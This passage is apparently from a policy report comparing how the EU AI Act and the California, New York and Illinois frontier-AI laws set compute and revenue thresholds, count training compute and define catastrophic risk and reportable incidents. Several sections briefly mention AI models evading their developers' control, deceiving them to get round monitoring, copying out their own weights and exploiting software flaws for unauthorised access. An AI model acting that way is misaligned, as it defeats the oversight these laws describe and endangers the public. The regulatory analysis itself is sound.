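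The annex also mentions biological sequences as a type of input. The 2023 American order set a separate threshold for models trained on such data, whereas the EU can deal with them case by case. But only a general-purpose model can be in the stricter class. A tool that only designs proteins probably isn't general-purpose by the reasoning the Commission applies to chess and weather models, so the Commission couldn't designate it, however dangerous it was.

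The stricter duties apply to a designated model from the day the Commission informs its provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new, detailed and objective reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission may also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. In that case, the duties apply from the date the model qualified, and the provider risks a fine. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

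### What counts as training compute

Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, but the Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The count starts with the main training run and continues for the whole life of the model, so a provider that keeps improving a released model could cross the threshold years later. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower the count by using less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster.

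Synthetic data (training data that a model has generated) can add a lot to the compute total. If the data aren't publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate all of them, even those it discarded. The Commission gives the example of a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The provider must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the ten.

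Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the standard approximation, the training takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is well below the threshold. But half a trillion of those tokens are synthetic. To get them, the developer had a model with 400 billion parameters write 5 trillion tokens, and kept the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds

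2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.03 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission. Counting only the text the developer kept would have given a total of about 6.7 × 10^24.

Providers may leave out the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, since nobody can reliably tell it from other public data. Read literally, this would let the developer in the example fall back below the threshold by publishing its larger model's output. Providers may also leave out the compute for safety tests, failed experiments, auxiliary models (such as a reward model that grades answers during training), and research that only helped staff learn how to train models better.

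The most consequential exclusion is probably the one for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The larger model's training compute doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. Counting all of it would be odd, since even a tiny model could then be assigned 10^26 FLOP. But excluding it weakens the link between compute and capability, because the smaller model can acquire skills that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch.

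For providers that would rather count chips than parameters, the Commission gives this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H each chip's maximum speed, and U the share of that speed they reach in practice. The Commission uses a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes the chip can reach half of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days.

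An estimate may be off by 30% in either direction, as long as the provider makes it in good faith and documents its assumptions. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24, the true figure could therefore be 1.04 × 10^25. This doesn't matter much for the largest developers, whose totals are many times the threshold, but for those close to it, an estimate may not show which side they are on.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

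Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained. The Commission treats such a company as a new provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Treating every such company as a provider would be unreasonable, but exempting them all would let a company escape the Act by starting from someone else's model.

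Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is roughly 1.3 × 10^25. A company could therefore use more compute to modify that model than the amount that triggers the presumption for a new one, and still not count as a provider under this criterion. Reaching a third would cost about $9 million at Heim and Koessler's rental prices. The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach a third at present and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

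If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone modifying a very large model whose compute is undisclosed can therefore face a lower limit than someone who knows the true figure.

The Commission made the criterion relative because the compute needed to train on a given amount of new data grows with the size of the model. Under a fixed number, the same modification would have counted as minor on a small model and major on a large one. The relative criterion is a sensible measure of how much training someone has done, but a poor measure of danger. Training away a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of a third of the model's training compute, and may raise the risk more than months of legitimate improvement.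 Because the one-third rule is only indicative, the Commission could perhaps still argue that such a change significantly alters the model's systemic risk.

Otherwise the responsibility probably stays with the original provider. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards.

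Someone who becomes a provider in this way has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier also takes on the stricter duties.

### Two tiers of duties

The table lists providers' duties in each class, as the Commission describes them in its guidelines. The open-source column covers only models without systemic risk. Providers of open-source models with systemic risk have the same duties as other providers in that class.

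| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
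| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against attack | No | No | Yes |

The duties for all models mostly require providers to share information. A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model needs to know what the model can and can't do, and a novelist may want to know whether her books were in the training data. Open-source providers get relief from the documentation duties because they already publish the model's parameters and architecture. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, since releasing a model doesn't reveal what it was trained on.

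The Commission counts a model as open-source only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without paying. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement once a company has more than a certain number of users. The Commission does allow licences to include narrow safety restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to the public.

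In the stricter class, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including after release. It must also report serious incidents, a duty that comes much closer to covering individual harm. Under the Commission's definition, taken mostly from the Act's rules on AI systems, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Major security breaches also count, including the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out.

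The provider of a very capable model might have to report a single death, such as a user's suicide to which the model contributed, even though one death is not a risk to society as a whole. The provider of a smaller model would have no such duty under this chapter after an identical death. The scope threshold determines which providers must report incidents to the Commission, but those incidents can be on the scale of individual misuse.

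### How the Code of Practice narrows the risks

A duty to assess every risk to public health, security, fundamental rights and society would be almost impossible to carry out or enforce. The Act therefore provides for a voluntary Code of Practice that turns the duties into specific measures. The Code's safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess for models in the stricter class.

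They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. The first three are close to the dangers listed in Biden's 2023 order.

The Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond these four, and fundamental rights are among the areas they must consider. A signatory can't skip the assessment of biological weapons by deciding they are irrelevant, but for discrimination or privacy it first judges for itself whether its model poses a systemic risk. If it decides not, there may be little further to assess.

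According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the Commission's summary of what the most advanced providers must address includes threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, so the Commission doesn't seem to regard these rights as an afterthought. The summary describes all of them as risks of large-scale harm. The Act's broad wording has thus become a list that looks quite similar to American ideas of catastrophic risk, with manipulation and an open-ended category added.

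Signing the Code is optional. The Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow it, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. Other providers must show another way that they comply, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and access to their models. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Code is a stopgap until the EU has harmonised technical standards. Unlike following the Code, complying with those standards would create a legal presumption that the provider meets the corresponding duties.

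### Is "systemic risk" too vague?

Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the term "systemic risk" creates more uncertainty than it resolves. Carey points out that in finance the term has a fairly definite meaning, that one failure can bring down the rest of an interconnected system. In the AI Act it also covers effects on democracy, rights and society that nobody knows how to measure. Carey thinks the legislators used the term to stand for their own uncertainty about what these models might do.

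Carey also finds the scope tests unclear. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by what the most advanced models can do, which he considers circular, and Annex XIII doesn't explain how to weigh its criteria against each other. The compute threshold is precise but doesn't show which risks the law is meant to prevent. It is also based on past models, so the Commission will have to keep revising it after newer ones appear. Carey compares this to EU fishing rules that regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the rule because catching the large fish left a weaker breeding stock.

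Carey's most serious objection is that if the law doesn't define the risks, the providers will, since they have the expertise and carry out the assessments. They also helped to write the Code, along with academics and civil society groups. He expects providers to favour risks that engineers can quantify, and cites as some evidence a draft of the Code that moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that providers had to assess to a list for "potential consideration".

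In guidelines published a month before Carey's article, the Commission had already addressed much of its argument. The Commission accepts that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". But in discussing the lower threshold, for general-purpose models, it argues that a precise list of capabilities isn't feasible for models with so many uses, and that providers need a test that is simple to apply. It also intends the level of high-impact capabilities to move as the most advanced models and their risks change.

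On scope, the Commission has the better argument. Carey is right that the threshold doesn't describe any particular danger, but a first filter doesn't need to. He also objects that providers can establish high-impact capabilities only after release. However, the procedure accepts forecasts of benchmark results before training has finished.

Carey's point about delegation is stronger. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and order the provider to reduce a risk, so the provider's judgment isn't final. But the Commission has to notice what the provider left out, and it will mostly be checking signatories against a Code they helped to write. This problem is limited because providers have to assess the four specified risks regardless of their own views, but it remains for fundamental rights, as Carey predicted.

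Carey identifies another gap between models and systems. An AI system is a product with a model inside it, such as a chatbot. He argues that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could cause serious damage if someone used it to run a power grid, yet most systems have only transparency duties. This somewhat understates the rest of the Act, which has separate rules for high-risk systems, whatever their training compute. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, those rules cover safety components in critical infrastructure, and the Act also bans some uses outright, including, from December 2026, tools that make sexual images without consent. But an amending law postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, so for now the gap is wider than the Act's design suggests.

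### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office, which supervises these models, gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

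The Commission still describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough. Mondaq, a site that carries lawyers' commentary, reports that the AI Office used those powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August.

One set of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal discussions. The AI Office is therefore enforcing both tiers of duties, and it has contacted more companies about the simpler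 tier.

A provider that ignores a request for information, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine, even though the request itself isn't a finding that anyone has broken the law. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. Companies that build products on a model can also file complaints against its provider, which gives the Commission a source of information besides the provider's own reports.

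The Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without the full legislative procedure. Article 51 requires it to update the threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites a report by the news service MLex. As of 27 July 2026, Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25.

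The same note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that meant postponing the work beyond 2026. If so, the Commission could set a new compute threshold before it has better measures of capability. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, and the Commission would depend more on its power to designate dangerous models that fall below it.

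## California, New York and Illinois: compute, revenue and a definition of catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models that use the compute threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's rescinded executive order. The laws also share a revenue test and an almost identical definition of catastrophic risk. California's legislators wrote the test and the definition after their governor vetoed a stricter bill.

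### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered a newly trained model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the two operation thresholds every year from 2027.

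The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill put no number on "mass casualties".

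Developers could not have released a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down completely and an outside audit every year.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so it would impose strict rules on a large model doing something trivial but not on a small one making critical decisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted part of the message in its analysis of the next bill, including his complaint that the solution was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of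 AI systems and capabilities".

Newsom was right that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models, which is presumably why Biden's order set a lower threshold for biology models. That is a reason to add a second test, but it doesn't show that the models SB 1047 covered were safe enough to leave unregulated. The law Newsom signed a year later has the same compute threshold and no test for small models.

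### What the expert group advised

Newsom also asked three academics to help the state work out a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, without taking a position on any particular bill.

The group advised legislators to decide what a policy is for before choosing a threshold to fit. The report mentions duties to disclose information, undergo outside assessment and report accidents. These might call for different thresholds, since publishing a web page costs much less than hosting a team of assessors. The group also mentioned the number of users as an alternative to compute. It wanted legislators to include a way to change thresholds, and to replace the metric itself when a new number isn't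 enough.

The report mostly leaves out individual misuse. Its list of subjects not covered includes the full range of ways people can misuse AI, jobs, and the environmental effects of data centres.

The state's expert group used "frontier" more loosely than the later law does. Its examples of frontier models in March 2025 include Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and falls far below the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. By the standard approximation, a model of that size would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, over thirty times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

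### SB 53: who is covered

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. In July 2025 the Assembly committee called it narrower than SB 1047 and "light-touch". By September, after further amendments, the committee called it "much narrower" and "very light-touch" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The Senate had passed it 37–0. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

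*California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA's online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, which Heim and Koessler would have left out. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the statute doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data.

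A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to and intends to use that much compute. The definition sets no minimum cost. It depends on how much compute the developer itself has used, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model seems to fall outside it, even if the company removes the safeguards.

A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a large technology company can't avoid the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

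Revenue is easy to check, and a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and safety staff. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up that has raised billions but not yet sold anything falls in the lower tier, however much compute it uses. The legislators seem to have accepted this risk knowingly, as they concede in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

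### What each tier has to do

All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to get in touch. None of these items describes the model's dangers, and most companies would probably publish them on a product page anyway.

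They must also avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They can't punish employees who work on such risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law.

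Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, a company must explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover security for unreleased model weights, incident response, and the risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

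So the statute sets no capability threshold. Each company chooses its own, and the state can fine a company that doesn't keep to it. A company with a weak framework can comply fully with the law, and a company with a strict one can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Unlike SB 1047, the law doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model.

Large developers must summarise in their transparency reports their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously within the company.

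Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident also breaks the law, but the act gives the state no civil penalty against it. Another statute might provide a remedy, and employees can sue over retaliation.

### Catastrophic risk, piece by piece

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is lost or damaged. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

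- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The threshold for victims is more than 50, and a fall in share prices doesn't count towards the billion dollars. The statute sets no minimum probability for a "foreseeable and material" risk. Companies make the first judgement, and one might include a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic while another doesn't.

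The second cause covers a cyberattack only if it happens without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model as an expert assistant, directs it at every step, and does $2 billion of damage to hospitals. The damage is twice the threshold, but because the gang supervised the model, the attack doesn't seem to fit any of the listed causes unless the model also evaded someone's control. SB 1047 would have covered it, since its definition included a model that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. SB 53 does cover expert-level help with a weapon, whether or not a human is in charge.

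The definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity and risks from combining a model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes risks from information a model provides if people can already find it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Without the condition on the source, a developer could excuse its model's answers by showing that a competitor's model gives similar ones.

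### Incidents below the catastrophic level

The definition of a "critical safety incident" includes some events smaller than a catastrophe, because if developers had to report only catastrophes, the state would ideally never receive a report. Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts if it causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts.

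The remaining kind of reportable incident does not require anyone to have been harmed, which makes it the closest thing in the law to an early warning system. A developer must report if a frontier model deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The cause still matters more than the size of the harm. If a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide while working normally and under its developer's control, this wouldn't be a critical safety incident in California, though it could be a serious incident under the EU's definition. Ordinary fraud wouldn't count in California either.

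Some alarming events also fall outside the definition. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, mentions models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed far below $1 billion, a developer would have to report such a break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the statute describes. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, but the narrow definition is an obstacle to that.

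The whistleblower rules cover more models because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report concerns about one of its models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the specific protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

### New York's strict law and its replacement

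New York passed a stricter law, then replaced it before it took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. By then she had negotiated changes with legislators, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

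The original bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), closely resembles SB 1047. A frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. The developer calculated that cost from average cloud prices at the start of the final training run. The duties applied to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. These developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

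The original Act also covered distilled models if the compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the Act could reach models below even the EU's threshold. But the clause mainly covered the small models of companies that were already spending heavily on large ones. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model would have had no duties, because it would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer.

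The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, replaced all of this with California's definitions. The table compares the versions.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, first version | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Minimum compute cost | $100 million | $100 million | None |
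| Separate test for derived models | Fine-tuned models | Distilled models | None |
| Strictest duties apply to | All covered developers | Developers with over $100 million in compute spending | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Victims | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | No | No | Yes |
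| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |

Hochul's stated reason for the amendment was that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as narrowing the class of large developers. The amendment narrowed the strict tier but widened the lower one, because a developer whose 10^26 run costs less than $100 million now has some duties, where before it had none. It also lowered the number of victims that makes a harm catastrophic, although the new definition requires that the harm come from a single incident.

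The loss of the release ban seems more important than any change in the numbers. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, published in November 2025 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the RAISE Act as the better model because it required reasonable safeguards and gave the state recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. Four months later, the act no longer contained those provisions. The maximum fines also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

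New York added several requirements to California's scheme. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A framework must describe "in detail" how a large developer handles each subject. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They must also pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

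The office's power to make rules may matter more, because it can consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident, without a new law. A separate bill introduced in the New York State Senate would have the office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. That would restore some of what the amendment removed, since a company could no longer comply by adopting a framework that required almost nothing of it.

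### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk. It has the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as New York's law, and a similar filing requirement. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later.

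Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit of each large frontier developer, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, also required audits, so Illinois has brought back part of it.

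Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. It can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

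The audit requirement partly reduces regulators' dependence on what developers tell them. An auditor who can read the internal test results is much harder to mislead than a member of the public reading a transparency report. But the audit checks compliance, so if a framework allows the release of a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, and the developer follows the framework, the auditor could find nothing wrong. The audit clause also covers only the section on frameworks and transparency, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported its incidents. The state receives the redacted report too, and the Act gives it no express right to the full one.

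### A developer with $300 million in revenue

Suppose a developer had $300 million in revenue last year and no affiliates, and has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is twice the compute threshold, so it is a frontier developer in all three states, but its revenue is too low to make it a large one. The table shows its position from January 2027 and includes the Illinois duties that begin in 2028. "Large only" marks a duty that does not apply to it because of its revenue.

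| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Tell an authority about imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Not in this Act | Yes |
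| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | Large only | Large only |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large only | Large only | Large only |
| Report on risks from internal use | Large only | Large only | Large only |
| File an ownership statement and pay fees | No such duty | Large only | Large only |
| Undergo an annual independent audit | No such duty | No such duty | Large only |

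None of the three states' laws requires the developer to test its model for dangerous capabilities. If it does test the model and finds that it can help a novice make a nerve agent, these laws don't stop it from releasing the model, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about the risk. It would break the law if it then failed to report an incident, but the penalty clauses for that failure in all three laws apply only to large developers.

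Under New York's first version, by contrast, the same developer would have counted as a large developer, because its training run would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. It would have had to publish a safety protocol and could not have released the model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk. At the rate Heim and Koessler estimate computation is getting cheaper, the same run would cost only $70 million about two years later, and the developer would then have had no duties under that version. The EU AI Act has no revenue test for its stricter class. The model is at twenty times the Act's threshold, so the developer would have to evaluate it and reduce its systemic risks.

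If the developer's revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer at the start of 2028, even if its model has not changed. Its Illinois audit duty would begin 90 days later. It could stop being classed as a large frontier developer if its revenue later fell.

### Putting the laws into practice

Only California's law is in force so far. Singer and colleagues write that officials are still deciding which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort through information about incidents. They call the approach "trust but verify", meaning companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. They also think California needs more organisations capable of evaluating models to carry out these checks.

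They know the law well but aren't independent of it. Scott Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 expert report. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, which develops frontier models.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, likewise describes the three laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed to gain traction, while modest ones that copied industry practice became law. This fits California well but New York less well, since both houses passed the strict version and the governor signed it before the amendment replaced it. Illinois's audit requirement, which became law just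 after the period CSIS covers, also doesn't fit neatly because it goes beyond disclosure.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute and revenue meet these criteria better than capability tests do.

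The department must also aim for a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A moving frontier would be a reason to raise the threshold, although the models no longer covered would be no safer than before, as with Kumar and Manning's relative threshold. An earlier commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised the opposite concern, that more efficient training would produce riskier models below 10^26. The legislators mentioned this possibility in their findings, but their instructions to the department are about keeping up with the frontier.

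The department can only recommend changes to the thresholds, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to make them. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that SB 53 "lacks updateability". SB 1047, by contrast, would have let an agency change the bill's compute thresholds by regulation.

California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual incident reports from 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three states will combine and anonymise the incidents, so readers may learn how often frontier models deceived their developers, but not which models did so.

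## Capable models that fall below the compute line

None of the three state laws covers a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model trained with about a thirtieth of that amount that matched leading American chatbots on many tests.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any given token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard approximation gives

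6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is a third of the EU's threshold. If every parameter had taken part in every token, the total would have been about 6 × 10^25, or six times the threshold.

Estimating compute from chip hours gives a higher figure. DeepSeek reports using 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. With the European Commission's default figures for the H100, that comes to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, still half the threshold. DeepSeek put the rental cost at $5.6 million, excluding its earlier research and experiments.

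A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The table compares both models with their rivals, using scores from DeepSeek's two papers. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has PhD-level science questions, AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students, and SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts. The compute figures are estimates from published numbers of parameters, tokens and chip-hours.

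| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 75.9 | 59.1 | 39.2 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 71.6 | 49.0 | 23.3 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 23.3 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 72.6 | 49.9 | 9.3 | 38.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not published | 78.0 | 65.0 | 16.0 | 28.4 |
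| DeepSeek-R1 | About 3.5 × 10^24 | 84.0 | 71.5 | 79.8 | 30.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | Not published | Not given | 75.7 | 79.2 | 47.0 |

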